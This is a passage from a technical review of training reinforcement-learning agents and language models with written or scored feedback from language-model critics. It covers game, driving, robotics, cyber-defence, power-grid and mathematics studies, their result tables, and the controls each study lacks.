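| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
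| Trained with the penalty | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Trained for points, steered with α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Trained for points, steered with α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
| Llama 2, prompted | 12.8 | 104 | 101 |
| Llama 2, prompted to be ethical | 12.4 | 97 | 99 |

The penalty lowered the agent's score by 7% and removed about nine-tenths of the violations that training for points had added. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that steering leads to more ethical behaviour than the penalty does, which is true if only violations count. At α = 0.5, violations fall by a further 6 points, but the steered agent gives up more than three-quarters of the penalty-trained agent's lead over random play. Steering is more attractive when the owner can't retrain the agent, or expects to change the rules often.

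The prompted agents scored about as many points and caused about as much harm as random ones. A current model would play far better than Llama 2, so these figures are not a fair test of policy prompting today.

Steered agents that killed and injured less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in these games. A training penalty could have the same side effect if it covers only one kind of misconduct.

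Only one agent was trained for each method on each game, and it played ten times. The gap between 162 and 106 is probably too large to be luck, but the smaller differences in the table could easily change with another training run.

### Drivers that slowed down

In driving, safety has an obvious trade-off with speed. Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, trained a small network to drive in simulated motorway traffic. The simulator's reward R lies between 0 and 1, and combines speed with a penalty for collisions. After each action, a language model read the car's speed and its time to collision with the vehicle ahead, both before and after the action. It then scored the action from 0 to 10. The program divided the score by 10 to get s, and combined it with R in one of three ways:

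- dense: R + s
- averaged: ½R + ½s
- centred: R + (s − ½), rescaled to lie between 0 and 1

The centred, averaged and dense rewards all rank every way of driving in the same order. The centred reward lies between −0.5 and 1.5 before rescaling, so the rescaling has to add 0.5 and halve the result. This gives (R + s)/2, which is the averaged reward. The dense reward is twice the averaged reward.

The researchers tested each trained network on 100 drives in each of three settings: a motorway, a simplified motorway, and a merge. The table shows averages over the three settings after 50,000 training steps, with the study's speed scores converted to metres per second. Success means finishing without a collision.

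| Who trains or drives | Qwen3 (14 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with R alone | 80%, 26.9 m/s | 80%, 26.9 m/s |
| Dense | 90%, 22.9 m/s | 92%, 22.8 m/s |
| Averaged | 56%, 27.7 m/s | 98%, 22.7 m/s |
| Centred | 78%, 26.8 m/s | 97%, 22.6 m/s |
| The language model drives | 63%, 23.5 m/s | 87%, 20.9 m/s |

(The first row has no language model, so its two entries are the same run.)

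With Qwen3, the averaged and centred rewards gave success rates of 56% and 78%. Since the two rewards are the same, the 22-point gap must come from chance, either in training or in the model's answers. Anvar and colleagues used a single seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run), so this gap is the table's only indication of how much results vary by chance. The 10-point gain from the dense reward with Qwen3 is less than half as large, so it may also be due to chance.

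Gemma 3 gave more consistent results. In all three versions, the car crashed less often and slowed to under 23 metres per second, although the prompt asked for about 30 when safe. The model's own judgement probably accounts for some of this, since it drove even more slowly and never changed lanes when it controlled the car itself under similar instructions. As a critic, it also received no information about the other lanes, so it couldn't assess whether a lane change was safe.

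There is another possible explanation that doesn't involve the model's judgement. The dense reward never subtracts anything for an action the critic dislikes. It can be written as

$$R + s = R + 1 - (1-s)$$

which is a constant bonus of 1 per step, minus a penalty for whatever the critic dislikes. If a collision ends the drive, the constant bonus pays the car for staying on the road, and driving slowly is an easy way to do that. A comparison run with a constant bonus and no language model would have separated the two explanations, but the study had no such run.

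Slow driving also works unusually well in this simulator, because faster traffic pulls away and leaves the car on an empty road. Even without a language model, the car became slower and safer with more training. Its success rate rose from 63% after 20,000 steps to 80% after 50,000, while its average speed fell by about one metre per second.

When Tetteh and Fleming used image-based signals in another simulator, the rate of catastrophic outcomes in the heaviest traffic fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, but those cars may also have just been driving more timidly.

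### Rewards at the decisive moments

Asking a language model about every step takes a lot of compute when training involves a million attempts. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, Yan and Yang, 2025) introduces ULTRA, a method that asks for advice only on the steps GPT-4o judges to be critical. It starts with an agent that has stopped improving. GPT-4o reads a description of the agent's recorded attempts and picks out critical states, where the choice of action has a large effect on later rewards. In one version, GPT-4o suggests a better action for each critical state, and the agent takes it instead of its own. In another, GPT-4o gives the agent's action a positive or negative reward, which the program adds to the game's reward. A third version does both.

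The tests used the video game Pong and three simulated robots that learn to move forward: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". The table shows average returns.

| Method | Pong | Hopper | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.3 | 3,572 | 3,640 | 5,865 |
| ULTRA, actions only | 0.4 | 3,842 | 3,804 | 6,024 |
| ULTRA, rewards only | 0.5 | 3,891 | 3,957 | 6,102 |
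| ULTRA, both | 0.8 | 3,987 | 4,206 | 6,250 |

The version in which the language model supplies only rewards is closest to in-loop critique, and it improved the robots' returns by 4% to 9%. The best results required the language model to choose some of the actions as well.

This study tested whether other extra rewards would work as well. On the hopper, the researchers kept GPT-4o's critical states but replaced its rewards with a novelty bonus, which pays the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. The return was 3,789, which kept about two-thirds of the gain over PPO even though nothing judged the agent's actions. If the PPO figure describes the agent before its additional training, some of that gain may come from training longer. In Pong, the novelty bonus reached 0.35, only a quarter of the gain from GPT-4o's rewards, but the scores there varied by 0.1 to 0.2 between runs.

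A second check kept GPT-4o's rewards but had a separately trained network choose the critical states, and the hopper's return was 3,802. GPT-4o therefore seems to have helped both by finding the critical states and by judging them, though each added only about 100 points. Tan and colleagues averaged over several seeds but did not report how many.

Robot arms are a harder case because their reward often only separates success from failure. In *LAGEA*, Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) gave a small vision language model some frames from each attempt and had it fill in a fixed form on what went wrong. A text encoder turned the completed form into a list of numbers, and the system learned to match these numbers with camera images from successful moments.

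The program then added reward when the robot's view moved closer to the goal or to the encoded feedback, and subtracted reward when it moved away. It gave the feedback more weight around key moments, such as when the view came close to the goal or changed quickly. This extra reward applied only while the task reward still indicated failure, and it faded as the robot improved. The method is based on potential-based shaping, which normally guarantees that the extra reward doesn't change which policy is best. That guarantee doesn't hold here, because the method squashes and reweights the differences so that they no longer cancel.

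The most useful comparison is with FuRL, an earlier method that rewards the robot at every step for images that resemble the goal, because it shows the effect of frequent rewards without criticism. SAC (soft actor–critic), a standard algorithm, was trained here with only the task reward.

| Tasks | SAC | FuRL | LAGEA | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten arm tasks, fixed goals | 37.0% | 76.0% | 80.0% | 5 |
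| Ten arm tasks, random goals | 49.8% | 64.6% | 70.4% | 5 |
| Four further arm tasks | 34.2% | 44.2% | 51.7% | 3 |

The improvements of 5.3%, 9% and 17% that Chowdhury and colleagues report are relative gains over FuRL, equal to 4.0, 5.8 and 7.5 percentage points. With fixed goals, LAGEA beats SAC by 43 points, but FuRL already beats SAC by 39. The other 4 points come from two tasks on which success rose from 80% to 100%. With five seeds, that probably means one more successful training run on each task. The result for random goals is more convincing because LAGEA's average varied little between seeds, but more than half of that gain came from a single task, pressing a button.

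The form made a large difference on some tasks. When the vision language model wrote its feedback freely instead, average success over six tasks fell from 98.9% to 78.9%. Nearly all of the loss was on two tasks. One was the same button task, where success dropped from 93% to 10%. Chowdhury and colleagues explain that free text was often wordy, ambiguous or irrelevant, which made the guidance noisy.

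### Computer networks and power grids

The smallest intervention was in cyber defence. In *Ask the Expert*, Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with PPO to protect a simulated company network of 13 computers from an intruder. At intervals, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was given descriptions of recent moments when the intrusion had spread, and it recommended an action for each affected computer, such as restoring it. The agent received a bonus of at most 0.01 if it then took a matching action on a newly affected computer, and there was no penalty for ignoring the advice.

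The researchers compared this with plain PPO and with potential-based shaping, where the potential came from a threat score instead of a language model. They used two versions of the network and two kinds of attacker, one that heads straight for the main server and one that wanders. Returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Setting, after 300,000 steps | PPO | Best potential-based shaping | Bonus for following advice |
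|---|---|---|---|
| First network, direct attacker | −25.9 | −34.4 | −22.3 |
| First network, wandering attacker | −27.7 | −18.0 | −9.7 |
| Second network, direct attacker | −21.5 | −24.7 | −17.9 |
| Second network, wandering attacker | −30.4 | −34.2 | −28.6 |

The agent with the bonus scored highest in every setting, and its lead was often larger earlier in training. In the last setting, it scored −98.8 after 100,000 steps, compared with −139.9 for PPO. The bonuses in one 100-step attempt add up to at most 1 point, so they are unlikely to have changed the best policy much. Their main effect was probably to steer the agent before it had settled on a policy.

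It is less clear that the nudge came from the language model. When the latest advice doesn't mention a newly affected computer, the program offers the full bonus for restoring it. Part of the "expert" is therefore a fixed rule, and no comparison run used the rule alone. The first query comes after 20 rounds of 2,048 steps and later ones come every 10 rounds, so the language model had given advice at most once by step 50,000. Yet by then, in the first network against the direct attacker, the agent was already well ahead of PPO, at −86.7 compared with −122.9. Either a single consultation was remarkably useful, or the rule and luck contributed to the result. The study used several seeds but doesn't give the number.

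Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also put the critic under human supervision in their study of power grids, *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration*. They trained an agent to control generators hour by hour, at low cost and without breaking the limits on voltages and power lines. Their baseline was TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control, with a reward that already included adjustable penalties for broken limits.

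DeepSeek-V3.2 periodically scored the agent's decisions against operating rules written in ordinary language. The program added each score to the reward at every step until the next score arrived, which meant that many steps were scored on an earlier decision. In a third version, a human expert reviewed doubtful scores and could change the score or the scoring instructions.

| Grid | Method | Limits broken | Operating cost |
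|---|---|---|---|
| 30 nodes | TD3 | 7.41% | 577 |
| 30 nodes | With the language model | 4.26% | 555 |
| 30 nodes | With the language model and the expert | 2.53% | 613 |
| 118 nodes | TD3 | 9.61% | 212,000 |
| 118 nodes | With the language model | 9.33% | 142,000 |
| 118 nodes | With the language model and the expert | 8.29% | 178,000 |

On the small grid, the language model's scores made the agent safer and cheaper to run. The expert's corrections made it safer still but raised the cost by about 10%. On the large grid, the language model alone changed the share of broken limits by only 0.28 points, well within the variation of more than 1 point between test days.

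The expert was useful because the language model sometimes underestimated serious violations, which is dangerous here because a lenient score can repeatedly reward a bad decision. But the study used one seed and ten simulated test days. It also did not test the expert without the language model, so much of the improvement in the third version may be due to the expert.

### Penalties, bonuses and the missing control

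A critic's scores give the agent extra rewards, which can help it for reasons unrelated to the critic's judgement. A good control would give the agent rewards of similar size and frequency that don't depend on that judgement, as Cao, Shu and colleagues did when they placed RELC's rewards on random words. None of the studies below ran exactly this control, although some came closer than others. The problem is smallest when the critic only makes rare deductions for flagged actions, because these can't reward an agent just for continuing to act.

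| Study | What the verdict did | Training runs | Control for extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, text adventures | True penalty, on the reward or the action value | 125 per method (25 games, five starting points) | Partial: a weaker classifier with the same deduction |
| Wang, vase in a grid | True penalty, though other items could earn a bonus | Not reported | None |
| Mujtaba and colleagues, choice games | True penalty on the action value | One per game and method | None |
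| Anvar and colleagues, driving | Bonus in the dense version; the other two are rescaled versions of it | One seed | None |
| Tan and colleagues, ULTRA | Bonus or penalty at critical states | Several, number not reported | Novelty bonus at the same states, on two tasks |
| Chowdhury and colleagues, LAGEA | Bonus or penalty, only during failure | Five or three seeds | FuRL's frequent rewards for resembling the goal |
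| Martinez and colleagues, cyber defence | Bonus only | Several, number not reported | Potential-based shaping, but not the fixed rule alone |
| Tu and colleagues, power grids | Score added to a reward that already had penalties | One seed | None |

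## How are language models trained on written criticism, and how much do they gain?

Most of the agents in games, driving and control learned only from a score, but a language model can also read the criticism itself. This helps most on hard tasks, because a model learns almost nothing from a right-or-wrong reward when nearly every attempt fails. If all the attempts in a GRPO group score 0, every advantage is 0 and the parameters don't change.

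Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on tasks of this kind. One was Knights and Knaves, a puzzle in which some characters always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the solver must work out who is who. Before training, the model solved 5.8% of these puzzles and 0.1% of those in another task, Binary Matrix. If all the puzzles in a task are equally hard, 62% of groups of eight attempts at Knights and Knaves would contain no success, and 99% at Binary Matrix. The model would learn nothing from those groups. Song and colleagues also prove that with a success rate of ε, it can take on the order of 1/ε attempts to estimate even one component of the update reliably. That is about 17 attempts for Knights and Knaves and 1,000 for Binary Matrix.

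More training doesn't necessarily fix a model's failures. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by reinforcement learning until it stopped improving, after about 120 steps. Using eight times as many training questions brought no significant gain, and the model still failed 29% of its training questions on all four tries. It solved 55% of those questions when given a step-by-step critique of its failed answers, compared with 7% when told only that the answers were wrong.

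Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the search. Suppose a solution has L steps with S options for each. A learner told only that its answer is wrong may have to try S^L combinations. If the critique identifies the first wrong step, the learner can fix one step at a time, which takes at most about S × L tries. If the critique also supplies the right step, L tries are enough. For a route of five moves with four possible directions for each, that means 1,024, 20 and 5 tries respectively. The argument assumes that the critique is always right.

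### Retrying and learning from the better attempt

Zhang and colleagues built Critique-GRPO on this finding. In their method, the model retries a question only when every answer in a group is wrong, with its first answer and the critique in its prompt. The program then adds some of the new answers to the group, choosing correct ones first. If it adds one correct answer to eight wrong ones, the average reward rises to 0.11. The correct answer then has an advantage of +0.89 and each wrong one −0.11, so the model can learn from the question.

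The update treats the new answer as if the model had written it without seeing the critique, which is how training improves the model's first attempts. But without the critique, the model may assign the crucial words a very low probability, and an objective based on the probability π of each token would give those words little weight. Critique-GRPO therefore replaces π with π/(π + γ). With γ = 0.1, a token with a probability of 1% gets nearly as strong an update as one with a probability of 90%. With π alone, its update would be 90 times weaker than the other token's.

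The researchers compared Critique-GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that leaves out some of the normalisation. The Qwen2.5 model averaged 47.1% over eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge when trained with Critique-GRPO, and 42.7% with Dr. GRPO. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters averaged 68.3% and 64.5% respectively. The paper's headline gains of 15.0 to 21.6 points are larger because they are measured from the models' scores before training.

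Much of the improvement comes from very small tests. On AMC23, a set of 40 contest problems, the Qwen2.5 model solved 25 instead of 16, and those nine problems account for nearly two-thirds of its average gain. How the update weights the retries also mattered more than adding them to the training data, which gained 0.6 points. Selecting the better retries gained 0.7, and reweighting unlikely tokens gained 3.1.

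The critic was GPT-4o, which was stronger than the learners but did not see the reference answers. But the critic may not need to be stronger than the learner. DeepCritic, which is the same size as the Qwen2.5 learner, gave a slightly better result (48.0%). When Qwen3 criticised its own answers, it reached 68.1%, compared with 63.8% for ordinary GRPO.

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea with a method called GOLF. It puts all the failed answers to a question into one prompt, together with their critiques, so that the model can combine the usable parts of several failures. If no answer in the original group succeeded but a retry did, the successful retry replaces one of the failures. GOLF also trains retrying as a separate skill. This carries a risk because, as Tayal and colleagues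 point out, models trained to respond to critiques may learn to follow wrong ones too.

Huang and colleagues report that GOLF is 2.2 times as sample-efficient as reinforcement learning from scores alone, measured in training steps on three tests of chat and instruction following. On one test, GOLF took 80 steps to match the final result of a baseline whose rewards came from the same judge. But each GOLF step also generates a second, equally large group of answers, plus the critiques. If the baseline generated only one group per step, GOLF needed only about a tenth fewer answers to reach the same score.

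Final scores also improved. With Qwen3 (8 billion parameters), the average over five chat benchmarks was 69.3, compared with 67.0 for the same baseline and 67.1 for the best alternative. The reported gain for Llama 3.1 is much larger, from 40.9 with Critique-GRPO to 50.2, but it depends on one score of 69.7 that looks like an error. The paper's text gives a 12.7% improvement over the baseline on that benchmark, which would make the score about 49 and the average about 47.

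In the chat experiments, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters was both judge and critic, so it was far stronger than the learners. In the mathematics experiments, the critiques used the reference answers. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 learner scored 58.5% on the AIME 2024 contest after training with GOLF, compared with 55.1% after plain GRPO. On the 2025 contest, it scored 41.7% with GOLF and 38.0% with plain GRPO.

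The same experiments included Critique-GRPO, which scored 55.5% and 37.9% on the two contests, about the same as plain GRPO. With a 4-billion-parameter learner, it gained 3.0 and 0.5 points. Huang and colleagues ran it with simple critiques based on the known answer instead of GPT-4o's step-by-step critiques, so this is not an exact replication, but it suggests that the gains depend on the quality of the critique.

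Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *More Than a Score*, used retries in a different task, product recommendation. The learner was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the critic, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, played the customer. The critic read the customer's past reviews and other buyers' opinions of the product, then wrote a rating and a review without seeing what the customer went on to buy. For mobile phones and accessories, the right product was among the top ten recommendations in 5.3% of cases, compared with 4.8% for a method trained on scores alone.

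In this study, both methods generated the same number of candidates per step. Training without critiques needed about 1.9 times as many steps to reach the same training reward, but the full run with critiques took 1.47 times as long. If both runs had the same number of steps, training with critiques reached that reward about 1.3 times as fast in actual time.

### Learning to do without the critique

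Song and colleagues designed RLTF to improve a model's first attempts when no critic is available. During training, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters reads the problem and the learner's answer, but not the reference answer. It writes a critique of under 200 words that ends with a verdict. The learner then tries again.

The simplest way to use these conversations is multi-turn GRPO, which rewards both attempts. The critiques then help only the second attempt, because the first comes before the critique and the update for that first attempt still depends only on rewards. On Knights and Knaves, first attempts succeeded 35.2% of the time after this training, compared with 37.3% after ordinary GRPO without critiques.

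RLTF-SD (SD stands for self-distillation) moves the benefit to the first attempt. If x₀ is the original problem and y₁ the second attempt, the update is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \big(R(y_1)-\bar R_0\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1\mid x_0)$$

R(y₁) is the reward of the second attempt, and R̄₀ is the average reward of the first attempts. Only the problem, x₀, appears after the bar, so the model learns to write the improved answer without seeing the critique.

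Using R̄₀ as the baseline lets the model learn even when all the second attempts in a group succeed. Suppose one of eight first attempts succeeds, and all eight second attempts do. If the program subtracted the average of the second attempts, as GRPO normally would, every advantage would be 1 − 1 = 0, and the model would learn nothing from eight correct answers. With the first-attempt average, each advantage is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875, and it falls to zero only when the first attempts all succeed as well. With a good critic, groups in which all the second attempts succeed are common. If second attempts succeed 95% of the time, this happens in two-thirds of groups of eight.

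An unbiased update would also correct for the model having seen the critique when it wrote y₁. That correction is a product of one probability ratio per token, so it can become extremely large or small over a long answer. Song and colleagues tried clipped versions, found them unstable, and left the correction out, which makes the update somewhat biased but much less noisy.

The second method, RLTF-FM (feedback modelling), trains the model to predict the critique. It adds one term to multi-turn GRPO:

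$$J_{\text{multi-turn}} \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb E\big[-\log \pi_\theta(c\mid x,y)\big]$$

Here c is the critique of answer y to problem x, and λ sets the weight of the extra task. This term doesn't directly train the model to write better answers, but the model uses the same parameters to write answers and predict critiques, so learning about typical mistakes may help it avoid them. The critique of a failed attempt also gives the model up to 200 words to learn from, whereas the reward is a single zero. The supporting theory covers a simplified model early in training. It shows that predicting critiques changes parts of the model's internal representation that rare rewards barely affect, but it doesn't prove that answers improve.

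The table shows accuracy on first attempts without a critique, except in the last row, which shows a creative writing score from 1 to 10. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and DAPO and DeepMath are training sets.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, multi-turn | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
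| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
| LitBench (writing) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains are very large on Knights and Knaves and Shortest Path, and between 2 and 8 points on MATH500. Multi-turn GRPO usually doesn't improve first attempts, but it does on Binary Matrix. Perhaps the critiques led to the first successes on this puzzle, which the model almost never solved alone, and the skill then carried over to first attempts through the shared parameters.

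Changing the model's parameters seems to be essential. Song and colleagues also tested Feedback Descent, which uses the feedback to improve text without changing the model. It scored 0.055 on Knights and Knaves, no better than the untrained model.

It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from criticism itself, because the critic was almost 30 times the size of the learner. In one published example from Shortest Path, the learner wrongly concluded that there was no path through a grid, and the critique listed the correct squares one by one to the destination. That is practically a worked solution, although the paper presents critiques as a cheaper alternative to solutions. A control with only the verdict did worse, so the text did contribute, but the learner was never trained directly on the larger model's answers for comparison.

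### Scoring the first attempt again

SDPO, from Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, needs neither a second attempt nor a stronger model. It puts the feedback f into the model's prompt and recalculates how likely the model would have been to write each token of its original answer y. The model with the feedback is the teacher, and the same model without it is the student. Training minimises

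$$L(\theta)=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\;\Big\|\;\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\Big)$$

KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, y_{<t} is the answer up to token t, and each update holds the teacher fixed. In effect, the advantage of each possible next token v is

$$A_t(v)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

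This is the same kind of ratio that RICL used to measure the effect of a criticism on an agent's choice.

In one example, the task was to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model used `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback was "Don't include n." The teacher's probabilities differed from the student's mainly at the point where the code extends the range to include n. If the plus sign had a probability of 0.9 under the student and 0.1 under the teacher, its advantage would be −2.2, while tokens with similar probabilities under both would have an advantage of about 0. GRPO would have given every token in the answer the same negative advantage.

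The main test used 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The feedback consisted of error messages, failed tests and, when the model had found one, its own correct solution, with no language model critic. With Qwen3 (8 billion parameters), SDPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%, and SDPO needed only a quarter as many generated answers to match GRPO's final score. GRPO reached 44.1% in Huang and colleagues' runs on these problems, so SDPO's advantage may be smaller. The model was trained and tested on the same problems, and only the hidden tests were new, so the scores don't measure how well it would solve unfamiliar problems.

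Both parts of the feedback helped. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with only error messages and test results, 42.6% with only the model's own correct solutions, and 48.3% with both. The method can also work without written feedback. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was a successful attempt by the same model, it averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO.

SDPO depends on the model's ability to recognise its mistakes once it sees the feedback. Its advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with SDPO than with GRPO. The teacher also has to change more slowly than the student. When it changed as fast as the student, training eventually broke down, with a best score of 36.1%. A teacher that never changed reached 48.8%, and two that changed gradually reached 49.3% and 50.6%.

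Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used a similar method to train its commercial model Composer 2.5, announced in 2026. When the model makes a mistake partway through a long task, such as a bad call to a tool, the training program inserts a short hint at that point. The model with the hint serves as the teacher for that one message, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole task. This is close to what the courier's owner wants, which is a correction that applies only where the robot turned onto the flower bed.

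### Keeping the evaluation in words

In the methods described so far, a score or a probability ratio decides which answers training makes more likely. Natural Language Actor-Critic, the method by Hong and colleagues that forecasts in prose, does not use a score for this. The model writes a short forecast of what will follow its action. After one real step, it writes a new forecast from the new situation and combines it with what happened. Training makes the first forecast more like this combined text. An ordinary value function learns in the same way, but with numbers instead of sentences.

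The model then uses its forecast to assess the action, revises the action based on that assessment, and trains on the revised version. The task's reward affects the policy only through the text of the forecasts. The method does not separately score whether the revised action is better, so a convincing but wrong assessment can train the model to take a bad action.

One model plays all these roles, with no stronger critic and no reference answers. Hong and colleagues tested it on difficult maths problems, the game 20 Questions, and simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Training covered only the shop, so the airline requests tested generalisation. The figures are success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs.

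| Learner and method | Maths | 20 Questions | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters), better of PPO and GRPO | 52.5 | 18.4 | 32 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5, Natural Language Actor-Critic | 56.2 | 26.0 | 42 | 22 |
| QwQ (32 billion parameters), better of PPO and GRPO | 73.4 | 25.6 | 52 | 41 |
| QwQ, Natural Language Actor-Critic | 72.7 | 32.1 | 56 | 43 |

The smaller model improved considerably on the tasks with many turns. In maths, a form of self-distillation did slightly better (57.1%), and the larger model gained nothing over PPO. Hong and colleagues explain that a maths answer counts as a single action, so there are no later turns to forecast. They report a 30% improvement over standard reinforcement learning for 20 Questions and the shop. That fits the smaller model, but the larger one improved by only 8% in the shop. The larger model's 2-point gain on the airline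 task could easily be chance.

The written forecasts were less accurate than a plain value function. After conversion to numbers, they explained 33% of the variation in results for the shop, compared with 41% for a value function trained on the same conversations. Training on them still produced a better policy, probably because a written assessment can suggest what to do instead. In one comparison, the smaller model's success rate in the shop was 29% when it used the assessments only to choose the best of several sampled actions, and 42% when it used them to revise its action.

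### Penalising only confirmed faults

The closest of these methods to a penalty is RLAC, from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*. It is meant for tasks in which an answer can go wrong in too many ways to check them all. A biography may contain dozens of facts, and a program may have to handle endless unusual inputs. If R(s, a, c) is 1 when answer a to task s meets requirement c and 0 otherwise, the answer is fully correct only if

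$$\min_{c} R(s,a,c)=1$$

The critic names the requirement that an answer is most likely to fail, such as the accuracy of a doubtful date in a biography, and a separate validator checks it. If the validator confirms the fault, the answer scores 0, and otherwise it scores 1. Training then makes answers that scored 1 more likely relative to answers that scored 0. Training also rewards the critic for faults that the validator confirms.

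This design filters out false alarms, which limited the size of the courier's penalty. Suppose the validator is a camera above the flower bed that checks every crossing the critic reports. A trip round the bed then never loses points, so the false alarm rate q is 0 and the penalty weight λ has no upper limit. Even with the less accurate critic, which caught 70% of the crossings, the courier would learn to take the detour for any λ above 3/0.7, or about 4.3. Crossings that the critic misses still go unpenalised, because the camera checks only what the critic reports. With a single rule, the owner could use the camera alone. The critic becomes useful when there are many possible faults and checking for each one takes a lot of work.

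In the experiments, the critic started as a copy of the learner, and only the validator had access to the reference material. The first task was to write eight-sentence biographies, with Wikipedia as the reference. The table gives results for Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters. FactTune-FS, the main baseline, checks every fact during training.

| Method | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts | Share correct | Checks during training |
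|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC made 5.7 times fewer checks than FactTune-FS. Its small lead in accuracy is less impressive, because its biographies averaged about 0.8 fewer wrong facts but also about 0.8 fewer correct ones.

In programming, Wu and colleagues used RLAC to train two 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. The models averaged 53.2 and 56.6 across several benchmarks, compared with 52.3 and 55.9 for a method that ran a fixed set of tests on every program. These gains are small, but RLAC used 2,000 of the roughly 22,000 training problems and ran 97.5% fewer tests.

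The method depends heavily on the validator. When the researchers replaced its decisions with random ones in the biography task, a 4-billion-parameter model got 60.7% of its facts right after training, slightly fewer than the 61.9% it got right before.

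## Is it the words that help, or only the verdict of right or wrong?

A language model that trains on written criticism usually gets other help too. It may make more attempts at each question, get a score for every step, find the correct answer in the critique, or copy a critic much stronger than itself. Any of these could improve its results even if the criticism were worthless, so each needs its own control.

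| Possible explanation of a gain | Control that tests it |
|---|---|
| More attempts | The same number of attempts without criticism |
| A denser numerical signal | Rewards of similar size and frequency that don't depend on the critic's judgement |
| A leaked answer | The answer without the critique, and a critique from a critic that hasn't seen the answer |
| Imitation of a stronger model | Direct training on the stronger model's output, or a critic no stronger than the learner |
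| The verdict | A message that gives only "right" or "wrong" |
| The content of the criticism | Criticism of a different attempt, in the same style |

PROVER's comparison with extra attempts was the first kind of control, and RELC's rewards on random words were the second. No study includes all six controls.

### Only "correct" or "incorrect"

Song and colleagues tested the verdict on its own in a control run of RLTF. The model still made two attempts, but between them it read "Your previous answer was correct" or "incorrect" instead of a critique.

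Song and colleagues compared full critiques with bare right-or-wrong verdicts on Knights and Knaves and on competition mathematics, using both the self-distillation method RLTF-SD and plain multi-turn GRPO. The full critiques gave better results except on first attempts at Knights and Knaves under multi-turn GRPO, where the two kinds of feedback did about equally well. They explain that, without distillation, neither kind has much influence on the first attempt. They published the comparison as training curves without final figures, so the size of the benefit is hard to state.

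Both versions included a second attempt and a verdict, so these can't explain the difference. But the control doesn't show whether the difference came from useful criticism or from a solution that the much larger critic wrote into its critique.

### The answer without the criticism

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests more of the explanations, because its baseline already imitates a stronger model. In ordinary on-policy distillation, the learner writes an answer and a stronger teacher model calculates its own probability of writing each token. Training then moves the learner's probabilities towards the teacher's.

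A teacher model is poor at continuing an answer that has already gone wrong, because it tends to follow the mistake. The researchers had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher continue a 1.7-billion-parameter learner's failed answers to maths problems. The teacher was right 82% of the time when it started from scratch, but only 29% of the time when it started seven-eighths of the way through a failed answer. Half of its failures in the second case ended in the learner's own wrong answer. The teacher was better at listing the errors in the same texts: 73% to 81% of those it named were real, even where its continuations nearly always failed.

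Their method, CriticOPD, makes use of this. The teacher reads a failed answer and the correct result, then lists each error with a short fix. The learner keeps its answer up to the last error, reads the list and rewrites the rest. The advantage of each rewritten token is

$$A_t=\log \pi_T(y_t\mid h_t,c)-\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid h_t)$$

where π_T is the teacher, π_θ the learner, h_t the problem and the answer so far, and c the critique. Only the teacher sees c at this stage, so the learner has to do without it.

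Over three runs, the learner averaged 54.7% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 50.1% for ordinary distillation. A learner with 0.6 billion parameters improved from 34.8% to 38.9%. Imitation alone can't explain these gains, since both methods imitate the same teacher. The researchers then tested different versions of the feedback, with one run each.

| Feedback for the rewrite | Average | Compared with ordinary distillation |
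|---|---|---|
| Critique and correct answer | 54.6% | +4.5 |
| Critique only | 53.7% | +3.6 |
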